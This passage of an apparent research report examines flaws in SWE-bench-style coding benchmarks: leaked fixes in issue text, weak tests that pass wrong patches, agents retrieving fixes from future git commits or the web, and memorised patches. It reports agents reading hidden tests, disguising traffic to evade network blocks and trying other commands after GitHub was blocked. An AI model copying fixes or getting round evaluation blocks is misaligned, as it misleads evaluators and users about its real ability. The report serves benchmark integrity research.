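Aleithan and colleagues also built a new set of 548 tasks from issues opened between November 2023 and August 2024. They chose these dates so the models could not have seen the fixes in training, and they left out issues that contained the solution. SWE-agent with GPT-4 solved 0.55% of the new tasks. AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o solved 3.83%, compared with 18.83% on the original leaderboard.

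The thesis gives SWE-agent's score on the new tasks as 1.99%, or about 11 solved tasks, instead of 0.55%, or three. But the thesis's cost figures, $3.59 per task and $655 per solved task, imply that SWE-agent solved three. Both scores are very low, but the difference affects any calculation of how far the score fell.

AutoCodeRover's large drop is between two scores that were graded differently. According to the thesis, the scores on the new tasks count only passing patches that reviewers accepted after inspecting them by hand. On average, reviewers rejected about 68% of the passing patches. The 18.83% is an ordinary leaderboard score, with no such inspection. If the average rejection rate applied to AutoCodeRover, it passed the tests on about 12% of the new tasks, and more than half of the apparent drop comes from the stricter grading.

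The mix of projects also changed. The new set leaves out Django, whose developers track bugs in their own system rather than on GitHub. Django supplies 37% of the tasks in Full. An agent that solves 25% of Django tasks and 15% of the others would score 18.7% on Full and 15% on a set without Django, even if neither set had any leaks.

Filtering out leaks also tends to make the task set harder, because a bug that a user can diagnose and fix while writing a report is probably easier than average. The new tasks also remove any advantage from memorised fixes. The lower scores are good evidence that these agents did worse on new tasks, but they can't show how much of the difference is due to leakage.

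### Whether a suggested fix is a flaw

Some people who build coding tasks regard leaked solutions as a flaw. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes an AI agent that reads a pull request and writes an issue for it. Its instructions forbid revealing the solution, and forbid naming internal functions or files unless the pull request's description mentions them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) lists weak tests, as well as solutions in the issue text, among the reasons a patch can pass.

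The case for this view is that most people take a high score on SWE-bench to mean that an agent can find the cause of a bug and work out how to repair it. An agent that copies the code from the SymPy report has put it in the right place, but has not found the cause or worked out the repair.

The argument against treating such reports as a flaw is that real reports often contain suggestions, and a programmer who received one would use it. Part of the work is deciding whether to trust the suggestion, since *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a study of hallucination in AI agents, notes that users may misdiagnose the cause of a bug or propose speculative fixes that don't address it. The user who reported the `SQLCompiler` bug, for example, offered only a stopgap, and an agent still had to decide whether it was good enough.

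Some text that looks like a leak is also a necessary part of the request. The prompt for the thesis's detector includes three worked examples, and its example of a direct leak is a proposal to add three settings to Django. The user lists the settings' names and default values, beginning with `LANGUAGE_COOKIE_SECURE = False`. An agent could copy this list into the code, but without it the agent would have to guess the names, which any test of the settings has to use. Removing the list would create the same problem as the hidden `get_annotation` function in pylint.

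*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) states that a passing score supports a claim about an agent's capability only if the benchmark matches the work the claim is about and the agent has not been exposed to the solution before or during the task. These two conditions conflict when real issue reports contain fixes.

Whether to keep the suggestions depends on what the score is meant to show. A company that wants to know how many of its incoming issues an agent can close should keep them, provided its own users write similar reports. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can diagnose faults should remove them, or at least report the score on those tasks separately. Public SWE-bench scores are often used to judge diagnosis, so the direct leaks are a flaw in them, though the list of settings is not.

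### Leaks and the agents of 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this leak on more recent agents. The closest work is *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026), which examines how features of the issue, the repository and the required patch affect success across 51,000 tasks. It cites *SWE-Bench+* on leakage, but those results come from agents running GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

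The effect on a strong agent is probably smaller, because it would fail fewer tasks without the leaks. Suppose 38% of the tasks in Verified have leaks, the same share as among SWE-agent's passes, and an agent solves all of those tasks and 90% of the rest. It scores 93.8%. If the leaked tasks are otherwise about as hard as the rest, it would score about 90% without the leaks, so leakage adds less than 4 points. Even if 69% of the tasks had leaks, the share that the detector may have flagged in Full, leakage would add only about 7 points.

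By the same calculation, leaks could raise a weak agent's score much more. An agent that solves 15% of leak-free tasks could gain up to 32 percentage points if 38% of tasks had leaks, although AutoCodeRover's results suggest that the real gain would be far smaller. Researchers could measure the effect directly without much difficulty. They could repeat the removal experiment with a current agent, removing only leaks in the issue description, and run the agent several times on both the original and the edited text.

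## Tests that pass wrong patches

Aleithan and colleagues rejected 78 passing patches on SWE-bench Full for reasons other than leakage. These are false passes, which OpenAI's 2024 screening mostly did not look for. Four studies have since measured false passes on Verified, with estimates from about 8% to 22% of passing patches. Much of the difference comes from how each study decides that a patch is wrong.

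### How a wrong patch gets through

Sometimes the tests never run the faulty code. One agent's patch for a SymPy task catches the error type `SympifyError` but never defines it. Python looks up the name only if an error occurs at that point, and none of the tests causes one, so the patch passes.

Tests can also run the code without checking everything it should do. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the plotting library seaborn, whose `PolyFit` function fits a curve to a set of points. The task is to make it handle missing data. The developer's fix removes every point that lacks an x or y value and fits the curve to the rest.

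The hidden test blanks out five whole rows of a table, so those points lack both x and y. It then checks that the curve is the same as for a table without those rows.

IBM's SWE-1.0 agent wrote a patch that removes missing values from the x column and the y column separately. If the columns then have different lengths, the function stops with an error. The patch passes the test because both columns lose the same five entries there, so the lengths match and the remaining values still pair up correctly.

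The patch fails if only one value is missing. Yu, Zhu and colleagues added a test with seven points, one of which has a y value but no x value. The developer's version drops that point and fits a curve to the other six. The SWE-1.0 version ends up with six x values and seven y values, so it stops with an error, although the user had asked for a function that handles missing data.

A third case could be worse. If one point lacks x and another lacks y, the two columns have the same length but no longer line up, so the SWE-1.0 version would probably fit a curve to the wrong pairs without warning.

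The original test runs the developer's single-statement fix, so checking which lines the tests run would not have exposed the gap. To find it, someone has to think of an input that the test leaves out.

### Judging patches by reading them

Aleithan and colleagues judged 14 of SWE-agent's 112 passing patches on Verified to be incorrect and 11 to be incomplete, or 22% in total. They gave each patch only one label, so some of the 37 patches labelled as leaks may also be wrong. The 25 incorrect or incomplete patches make up 33% of the 75 passing patches not labelled as leaks.

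Reviewers can misjudge a patch when they only read it, and this seems to have happened in the study's example of an incorrect fix. Django's `OrderedSet` class stores its elements as the keys of a dictionary, and a user wanted to be able to reverse the set. The gold patch reverses the dictionary, while the agent's patch reverses the dictionary's keys. Reversing a Python dictionary gives its keys in reverse order, so the patches as described should do the same thing, but Aleithan and colleagues write that they produce entirely different outputs. This is a good reason to prefer studies that ran the code, though one doubtful label doesn't discredit the whole count.

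### Running the tests that SWE-bench leaves out

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) measured how many errors this misses. They ran all of each project's test files on 877 passing patches on Verified from three systems (CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands). They counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the gold patch passed. They repeated such tests 20 times with the gold patch to exclude any that fail at random, and they ignored tests that only check coding style.

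By this measure, 68 patches (7.8%) were wrong. Removing them lowers the three systems' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average. One of the 68 changed how Django encodes session data, the information a website keeps about a visitor. It passed the tests in the files the pull request had changed but failed another test of the function that decodes the data, so Django could probably no longer read what it had saved.

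This is the most reliable of the four measurements, because the projects' own developers wrote all the tests. The flaw is also easy to fix, since an evaluator can run all the tests except those that check style. But 7.8% is best read as a minimum, because a patch can pass every existing test and still be wrong.

### Searching for differences in behaviour

Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff to find errors that no existing test catches. It gives the language model GPT-4o mini the gold patch, the agent's patch and the relevant code, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. The test has to go through a function that the developers' own tests already call, because developers usually have clear expectations of such functions. PatchDiff then runs the test 20 times with each patch and keeps it only if one patch passes every time and the other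 fails at least once.

PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). A patch can differ from the gold patch without being wrong, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

One of the 22 patches, from CodeStory, changed a check in SymPy that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. When automatic evaluation was off, the check also rejected ordinary points. The patch skipped the check in that mode, which fixed the reported problem but let imaginary points through. Half of the 22 patches similarly did what the issue asked but broke something else. Eleven of the 22 passed every test the developers had written.

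The undecided cases involved details that the issues leave open. In one matplotlib task, saving a figure to a file crashed because the figure held a link to the canvas that displays it. CodeStory's patch leaves the link empty when the user loads the figure again, while the gold patch keeps the canvas accessible. The issue doesn't specify what should happen after loading.

If the 260 patches are wrong at the same rate as the 77, about 74 of them are wrong. Another 23 patches, not among the 260, failed the full set of developer tests. The total is about 97 wrong patches, or 11% of all passes, which inflates the scores by a little over 6 points. This estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. If they were all wrong, 31% of passes would be wrong.

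### How UTBoost adds tests

PatchDiff compares one agent's patch with the gold patch. Yu, Zhu and colleagues wanted tests they could add to the benchmark and use to grade later submissions too. Their tool, UTBoost, gives GPT-4o the issue, the original tests and an outline of the project's files. The model picks the three files where new tests would fit best, narrows the choice to particular functions and then lines, and writes the tests. UTBoost repeats this dozens of times per task to get varied tests.

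UTBoost then runs the new tests on two versions of the project, one with the gold patch and one with an agent's passing patch. Both patches are supposed to fix the same issue, so the results should match. If they don't, two of the researchers read the test and the patches and decide whether the original tests were inadequate. If so, they add the new test to the task and regrade all the patches that had passed the original tests.

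UTBoost found 36 tasks with inadequate tests, of which 23 are in Lite and 26 are in Verified (some are in both). On the 26 Verified tasks, its new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed, or 15.7%. This rate applies only to tasks with a known gap in their tests, not to the rest of the benchmark. UTBoost can find a gap only if an agent has already submitted a wrong patch that passes because of it, so the true number in Verified may be higher than 26.

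The study's better-known total is 345 wrongly passed patches, 176 on Lite and 169 on Verified. Many of these passed because the harness misread test output, not because the tests were weak. Django prints some results over two lines, with the test's name on the first and a description followed by "ok" on the second. The harness recorded the description, such as "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. Parsing errors like this affected the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. If a real test is missing from its list, a patch can fail that test and still pass the task. Parsing errors account for nearly half of the 169 patches on Verified.

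### How SWE-ABS adds tests

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, a preprint that shares two authors with *UTBoost*, searched much harder for gaps. They collected 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. For each task, they strengthened the tests in six steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and writes more tests that include unusual inputs.
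2. It reviews its own tests for demands that go beyond the issue, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them.
3. A program traces which nearby lines of code affect the changed lines or depend on them. If the tests don't run some of these lines, GPT-5 writes tests that do.
4. GPT-5 writes altered versions of the gold patch that are meant to be subtly wrong but still pass the original tests.
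5. Language models judge each altered version three times, and the majority decides whether it is relevant to the issue and whether it really behaves differently from the gold patch.
6. If a wrong version passes the current tests, GPT-5 adds a test that catches it. If an equivalent version fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

The astronomy library astropy provides an example of the last three steps. It reads a type of data file where the word "NO" marks a missing value, and a user asked for capitalisation not to matter. The gold patch accepts any mixture of capitals, but GPT-5 wrote a patch that accepts only "NO" and "no". GPT-5's patch passed because the existing tests used only those two spellings. A test with "No" would catch the error.

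The final tests must accept the gold patch, and an agent's patch counts as wrong if it fails any of them. Yu, Cao and colleagues checked the judgements in step five against human labels for 100 altered versions and found 98% agreement. But nobody reviewed each agent's patch individually, as Wang and colleagues did for their sample.

The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.78%, and lowered the agents' scores by an average of 14.6 points. The rejected patches came from 251 tasks, about half of Verified. The average drop was similar on a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Pro, at 16.5 points.

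UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, probably because UTBoost had strengthened so few tasks. Newer agents may also avoid the mistakes its tests were built to catch.

The result also depends somewhat on which model writes the tests. On a random sample of 50 tasks, scores fell by 19.4 points with tests from GPT-5 and by 15.9 points with tests from GLM-4.7, an open model.

### When stricter tests reject good patches

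Adding tests in this way can also make correct patches fail, because a model that writes tests from the gold patch may treat incidental details of that patch as requirements.

One SWE-bench task comes from pytest, a testing tool for Python, which crashed when it tried to display certain binary values as text. The developer's fix converts them safely and shortens the result to 42 characters. The issue has nothing to do with length, and the function the developer used allows 240 characters by default. But one of the SWE-ABS tests required the output to be no longer than 42 characters, so it would reject a working patch that kept the default.

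Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found overly strict ones in 53 tasks, or 10.6%. They call this a false-negative rate, but the share of rejected patches that were valid could be higher or lower.

They then corrected the tests for the 53 tasks, and the headline figure of 19.78% comes from the corrected tests. Without those tasks, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683, or 15.2% of the original 11,041. The 53 tasks make up 11% of the benchmark but account for 23% of the rejections. Their original tests may have been unusually weak, or the corrected ones may still be too strict.

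Two of the researchers also examined 100 rejected patches and sorted them by type of error. They found 47 logic errors, 35 incomplete fixes, 7 type mismatches, 6 mishandled boundary cases, 1 off-by-one error and 4 other errors. They had no category for valid patches that the tests had wrongly rejected, so their counts don't show how many of the 100 were valid.

Some of the rejections are clearly right. Sphinx, which generates documentation, has to turn Python code back into text. One agent's patch would print the rare expression `A[()]` as `A[]`, which isn't valid Python.

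Other patches are harder to judge. One Django task changes how Django passes a database password to PostgreSQL's command-line program, using an environment variable that must contain text. The gold patch first converts the password to text. Twenty-five patches skip this step and fail a new test in which the password is a number. Yu, Cao and colleagues treat the omission as an error, but by their account the issue only asks for the new way of passing the password, and most passwords are already text. Wang and colleagues might well have classed such a patch as undecided.

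### How many passing patches are wrong

| Study | Passing patches examined | Share judged wrong | What counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 112, from one system | 22% | Reviewers found the patch incorrect or incomplete |
| Wang and colleagues, all developer tests | 877, from three systems | 7.8% | The patch failed a test that the gold patch passed |
| Wang and colleagues, with PatchDiff | 877, with 77 checked by hand | About 11% | The patch failed a developer test, or reviewers were sure it was wrong |
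| UTBoost | 584, on 26 tasks with known gaps | 15.7% | The patch failed a new test that two researchers had reviewed |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041, from 30 agents | 19.8% | The patch failed any of the new tests |

Wu and colleagues warn against pooling such rates, because each depends on which patches a study examined and how it defined an error. The agents also differ, and SWE-agent with GPT-4 was far weaker than the ones in the SWE-ABS study.

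The two most useful figures, 11% from Wang and colleagues and 19.8% from SWE-ABS, conflict less than they seem to. The first is probably low because Wang and colleagues count every undecided patch as correct. The second is probably high because SWE-ABS counts every patch that fails a new test as wrong, although the new tests must also miss some wrong patches. The SWE-ABS figure is also well inside the range of 11% to 31% that Wang and colleagues' sample allows.

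A reasonable estimate is that between a tenth and a fifth of passing patches on Verified are wrong. If so, an agent's score of 78.8% would be about 8 to 16 points too high.

Better tests alone may not narrow this range much. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the patch was correct in two thirds of the cases they examined, because the issues did not specify the behaviour in question. A project's maintainers could settle many of these cases. METR has asked maintainers to review passing patches, but they judge style and quality as well as correctness.

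### What happens to the rankings

False passes matter more for rankings if some agents produce more of them than others. With UTBoost's corrections, 11 of the 45 Verified entries that Yu, Zhu and colleagues examined (24.4%) changed rank. The changes at the top were small. Amazon's Q Developer Agent had led with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. The corrections invalidated seven of Q's passing patches and three of devlo's, which left them tied at 53.6%.

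The SWE-ABS tests changed the rank of all 30 agents, in two cases by 11 places. ByteDance's TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro lost only 12 points and moved from second place to first.

Only 8.4 points originally separated the first of these 30 agents from the last. The new tests lowered individual agents' scores by 10.6 to 18.4 points, so a lot of reordering was almost inevitable. The new order isn't necessarily right, because a few overly strict tests could also move an agent several places.

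Rankings are much more stable when models differ more widely in ability. Yu, Cao and colleagues also applied their tests to 29 models that all used the same simple scaffold, with original scores from 8.0% to 74.4%. The new tests rejected about a fifth to a third of each model's passing patches, but no model moved more than three places in the ranking. A lead of two or three points on Verified is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another, while a lead of 20 points is unlikely to be due to weak tests.

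## Agents that look up the fix while they work

Every SWE-bench task comes from a bug that developers have already fixed, so an agent may be able to find the fix during the test instead of working it out (*run-time retrieval*). Agents have found fixes in the project's later history, which early task environments contained by mistake, and on the public web.

### How later commits survive a reset

The projects in SWE-bench use Git, which records the history of a codebase. Each time developers save a change, Git stores a snapshot of the whole project, called a commit, in a database inside the project's folder. Each commit links to the one before it. Branches and tags are names that point to particular commits, such as the latest version or a numbered release.

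Resetting a task's repository to the commit before the fix changes the visible files and moves one pointer back, but it deletes nothing from Git's database, so commits made years after the bug are still there. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that moving or deleting a pointer only changes which commits Git can reach by following links. If a tag marks a release that came out after the fix, an agent can start from that tag and follow the links back to the fix.

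A commit that no branch, tag or other reference leads to stays in the database until Git cleans up. By default, the cleanup keeps recent data and anything listed in the reflog, Git's record of where its references used to point. An agent that knows how Git stores its data can list and read these leftover commits.

A copied repository also keeps a link, called the remote, to the address it came from. SWE-bench's setup deleted this link, which stops Git from fetching anything new from that address. But the copy already included the later commits, so they were still on the agent's machine. A member of the SWE-bench team said the team had believed its code was enough to hide these commits.

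### The discovery of September 2025

Jacob Kahn, a researcher at Meta, reported the flaw on SWE-bench's GitHub page in September 2025, under the title *Repo State Loopholes During Agentic Evaluation*. In one of his examples, Claude 4 Sonnet was working on task 6202 from pytest. It searched the project's history, including commits made after the task's starting point, and found the fix. It then wrote that later versions of pytest had already fixed the bug and that it needed to apply the same fix to version 5.2.4. An earlier post on the blog bayes.net, *Claude 4 hacked SWE-bench by peeking at future commits* (2025), had warned of the same behaviour.

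Programmers often search a project's history to learn why someone wrote a line or when a bug first appeared. Gui therefore counts a routine look through the full history as honest work, even if it turns up later commits. But a developer who faced the pytest bug at the time could not have read a fix that nobody had written yet, so a run that copies the fix doesn't show how the agent would do on a new bug.

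The SWE-bench team removed the later commits from its environments. One member wrote that the flaw had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs and did not change the overall trend. A reader objected that the team had described its check as a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to examine existing runs, but still thought the effect was probably small. Another team member said the team had not noticed the flaw earlier because only recent models seemed to exploit it.

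The best evidence from that period supports the team. In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a language model to search its own logs for cheating, and people checked the successful cases. The logs covered several models, including GPT-5, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, each attempting 498 Verified tasks once. Only o3 had solved tasks by reading newer code, and it had solved two that way. Opus 4 had seen some later commits, but never the fix for the task it was working on. In their summary of the review, Hamin and Edelman put the share of Verified runs that succeeded this way at 0.1%, which they call a lower bound because the search could have missed cases.

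The flaw had a larger effect on the score of at least one later model. IQuestLab first reported a score of 81.4% on Verified for its open model IQuest-Coder-V1, then corrected it to 76.2%. According to *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a third-party review of the model, the company had used outdated environments that gave the model access to future commits. The difference is 26 tasks, although some of it could be ordinary variation between runs. The repair did not help evaluators who kept using old copies of the environments.

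### Runs with the history and the web closed

The larger measurements come from 2026 and mostly concern SWE-bench Pro, whose original environments had the same flaw. In June, Cursor, which sells a coding agent, published an audit of 731 runs on Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. A second model read each task and everything the agent did, without seeing whether the run had passed, and classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*).

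In 57% of all runs, the agent found the merged pull request or the repaired file online and copied the change almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository's history.

A few agents also found hidden tests. One came across a web page that displayed a task's hidden tests and gold patch. Another wrote the exact error message the tests expected into its code.

Cursor then ran the agents again in a stricter setup. Before the agent starts, this setup replaces the project's history with a single commit of its current state, then restores the history for grading. It also blocks web access except to approved package registries. Cursor ran both setups on Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages.

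| Model | Task set | Open | Closed | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Multilingual | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Multilingual | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | Multilingual | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multilingual | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Multilingual | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
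| Claude Opus 4.6 | Multilingual | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.6 also lost less than one point on Pro, which suggests that most of the fall for Opus 4.8 comes from losing access to the fixes. The strict setup also removes legitimate help, such as online documentation and the project's older history, but if agents generally needed that help, Opus 4.6's score should have fallen further. However, Opus 4.6 may use such material less than newer models do.

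Even the strict setup may have let some lookups through. Jain describes Cursor's network control as best-effort. In CAISI's logs, o3 sometimes installed a newer version of the library from a package registry and read the fixed code.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, since Jain's article recommends the company's own benchmark, CursorBench, over benchmarks built from public repositories. But Composer 2.5, whose score on Pro fell furthest, is also Cursor's. Jain gives no error rate for the model that did the audit, so the 63% is less certain than the falls in score, which don't depend on the audit.

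Scale AI found something similar when it revised Pro, though it too had a new version of a benchmark to promote. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that an unnamed frontier model had copied the reference solution verbatim from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Once Scale blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of these. The other 114 are 15.6% of Pro's 731 public tasks, which is close to the fall in Opus 4.8's score.

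A third comparison comes from *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), in which Zheng, Shang and colleagues made a separate repaired version of Pro. By Scale's account, 186 of one model's passes became failures when leakage was blocked, and 15 failures became passes. Some results would change between runs even if blocking had no effect, but chance alone should produce about as many changes in each direction. The net loss of 171 passes is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the model gained from leakage. It would be 23 percentage points if the comparison covered all 731 tasks.

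### Whether the agents needed to look

An agent that copies a fix might have been able to work it out anyway. Cursor's two results for Opus 4.8 give a rough idea of how often this was true.

A score of 87.1% on Pro is about 637 solved tasks and 94 unsolved ones. If the agent retrieved the fix on 63% of the solved tasks, it solved 401 with retrieval and 236 without. In the closed run, where it had no access to the fix, it solved about 534 tasks. At most 330 of these could be tasks it had previously solved without retrieval (236) or failed (94), so it must have solved at least 204, or about half, of the 401 tasks on which it had retrieved the fix.

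The true share is probably higher, because the agent is unlikely to have solved all 94 of its earlier failures with less help. If it solved none of them but again solved the 236, it solved 298 of the 401, or 74%. Scale's figure of 237 out of 351, or 68%, is between the two estimates.

The 14-point fall is therefore a better estimate of how much Opus 4.8's score was inflated than the 63%, which only describes how the agent went about the tasks. Subtracting every task where it retrieved the fix would leave a score of only 32%, far below the 73% it achieved without access to the history or the web.

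Even an agent that can fix the bug may still find it easier to look up the fix. Retrieval is also safer on tasks with unfair tests, which OpenAI estimates are common in Pro. If a hidden test requires a function name that the description never mentions, the historical fix will have the right name, but the agent's own correct patch may not. Agents may have failed some tasks only in the closed runs for this reason. On those tasks the closed score understates the agent's ability, even though the open score came from copying.

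Even when an agent has no web access, it may solve a task by recalling the fix from training instead of deriving it. Gui describes a run in which GLM-5.3 Flash, an open model, had to repair a video decoder in the FFmpeg project. The model recalled that the project had fixed this bug and tried to download the repaired file. When that failed, it confirmed that the network was down, looked for later commits in the repository and found none. It then worked out a fix from the code it had, possibly helped by what it remembered.

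### Which agents look, and when

Jain concludes that retrieval is far more common among newer, more sophisticated models. This fits the three Claude models in the table, where the drop grows from 0.3 points for Opus 4.6 to 9.1 for Opus 4.8. It fits the GPT models less well, because their drops were generally smaller and did not grow in the same way, with GPT-5.5 losing slightly less than GPT-5.4 at the same effort setting.

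The effort setting also matters, and the prompt can too. On Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost 3.8 points at high effort, the same as GPT-5.4 in the table, and 8.2 points at the next setting up. Jain notes that the model tried to find the fix more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping.

Results for the same model can therefore differ greatly between studies. Gui gave Opus 4.8 and eight other models 20 tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, with three attempts at each. The environment had no later commits and no network access, and the agents could read the code and propose a fix but not edit anything. Nearly all the other models still looked for the answer, mostly on the harder tasks, by searching the repository's history, then Git's underlying database, and in some cases the rest of the computer.

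Opus 4.8 made no such attempts. Its only unusual behaviour was to inspect the installed packages on one task, which was sensible because the fault was in the build configuration. Gui takes this result as a sign that Anthropic has resolved the problem in recent Claude models, but Cursor's audit found the same model copying fixes on most of its tasks. The prompt, the effort setting or the available tools could explain the difference. Gui did not test any GPT models.

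Claude Opus 5, a newer model, seems to look up fixes much less often than Opus 4.8 did in Cursor's audit. When Scale left the network open, 32 of Opus 5's 642 runs on the revised Pro (5.0%) contacted sites that host code, and 25 of these downloaded the task's own repository. But Scale used a different scaffold, and it had already clarified many of the task descriptions and removed the later commits. Cursor's 57% counts successful lookups, while Scale's 5.0% counts any contact, so the gap is hard to explain by the measure alone. The clearer tasks could still explain part of it.

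Gui argues that models learn to look for fixes during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. For coding tasks, the reward usually depends on passing tests. If the training environments contain the fix, a model that copies it gets the same reward as one that works it out, and will tend to copy more often.

A case at the AI company Poolside is consistent with this. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) report that the Pro score of a model in training rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models, but its scores on other benchmarks did not rise similarly. The model was finding the fixes in the repositories' later history.

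### Blocking and forbidding lookups

After Poolside removed the later commits, its agents looked for the fix elsewhere. On one Django task from Verified, an agent tried to download the whole Django repository from GitHub and search it for the relevant change, but the download failed. With GitHub blocked, agents turned to package registries, web archives and another code-hosting site. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar case in which the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain GitHub actions and agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

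Online lookups can be blocked completely. In its revised version of Pro, Scale lets the agent's environment contact only the server that runs the model. An agent using Gemini tried to get around this by disguising a request for a software package as traffic to that server, but the request failed.

Blocking web access has a drawback, because some tasks need files from the internet and looking things up is an ordinary part of programming. Adams and colleagues point out that recognising a problem as similar to one already solved is an important engineering skill. On a task from another benchmark, their agent found a related program on its author's website and used it as inspiration rather than copying it, and they did not think this was clearly cheating. An agent with no web access can't show this skill, so its score measures a narrower ability than the one most users care about.

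Evaluators can instead tell the agent not to look for the fix. When Adams and colleagues added this instruction to the Pro tasks, a model that was especially prone to copying did it less but did not stop. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) had better results with three open models on Multilingual and another benchmark, DeepSWE. Telling the agents to construct original solutions drastically reduced lookups and had little effect on their ability to solve problems. Some agents apparently look up fixes partly because nobody has told them not to. An instruction also makes it fairer to penalise an agent that copies anyway. But it can't replace a technical block, because evaluators still have to read the runs to check whether the agent obeyed.

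None of the comparisons between open and closed runs used SWE-bench Verified, so they don't show how much retrieval contributes to the highest scores on it. The drops on Pro and Multilingual range from almost nothing to more than 20 points, which is too wide to apply to another benchmark. But the fixes for Verified's tasks are just as public, and an agent that finds them can also pass the tasks with unfair tests, such as the one that requires `get_annotation`. A score above 90% on Verified is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states whether the agent had access to the web and to the project's later history.

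## Fixes memorised in training

An agent with a clean repository and no web access may still have memorised the fix in training, since most fixes had been public for years before the benchmark existed.

A model trained on a project's code may not have memorised the fix for a particular bug, since models can't reproduce everything in their training data. Even a memorised fix may not raise the score, because a capable agent might have solved the task without it. A test can therefore show that a model has learned a lot about Django, or even that it can reproduce a patch, without showing how much its score depends on memorisation.

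Models have almost certainly seen the projects. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites two earlier results. Aleithan and colleagues found that 94% of SWE-bench's issues are older than the dates at which the most common models' training data ends. Another team searched the training data of StarCoder, an open model for code, and found duplicates of 10.6% of the tasks in Verified. The companies behind the leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer from the models' output what they have memorised.

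### Questioning models about the tasks

In February 2026, OpenAI reported a direct test of recall. For every task in Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could adjust its prompts after each reply, for instance by rewording the question or supplying the first words of the answer. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained, from "none" to "strong".

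GPT-5 had the task's description, gold patch and tests, so its questions could have given away the answer. OpenAI used a second judge to check the strong cases for such leaks, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI did not publish the number of such tasks, so the probes show that recall happens but not how common it is.

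The most convincing of the three published examples is from Gemini, which received only the number of a Django task, 11099, and a request for its description and patch. Django's pattern for valid usernames ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break, so a username could end with a line break. Gemini could not have worked out the fix from the task number, yet it gave the right file and line numbers and replaced `$` with `\Z` in both affected classes, exactly as the developers had.

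The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker. GPT-5's prompt described an issue in the astronomy library astropy as being about stopping an automatic conversion of certain arrays, and requested the code involved. Opus output four lines of code and the comment above them. But the developers' fix deleted those lines, so Opus had reproduced the code from before the fix, which any agent can read in the repository. This is good evidence that Opus was trained on astropy's code, but the prompt had already described what the fix should do.

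GPT-5.2 received an excerpt from the description of a Django task about login attempts without a username. It replied with the condition the developers had added, `if username is None or password is None`. The excerpt did not mention passwords, so the model had probably memorised the password check.

OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 remembered the main line of the fix and put the check in the wrong place. The developers' check comes after a step that looks for the username under another name, such as an email address. GPT-5.2's check comes before that step, so a program that passes an email address instead of a username could no longer log anyone in.

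Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar probe in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* and published rates. They gave each model the task's ID and a small part of the issue, then revealed more of the issue in stages. After each reply, human experts checked whether it contained details of the real fix that were not in the prompt.

For every model, the experts found clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of Verified tasks. But this includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which it might do from general knowledge of the project. On more than 18% of tasks, the model reproduced parts of the patch or the tests. Some of these matches could be good guesses, because many fixes are short and the model had seen part of the issue. Running the same probe on tasks newer than the models would show how often models produce such matches by guessing.

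### The 31 nearly impossible tasks

OpenAI first noticed signs of memorisation in the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved. Its example is task 14725 from Django, whose tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for.

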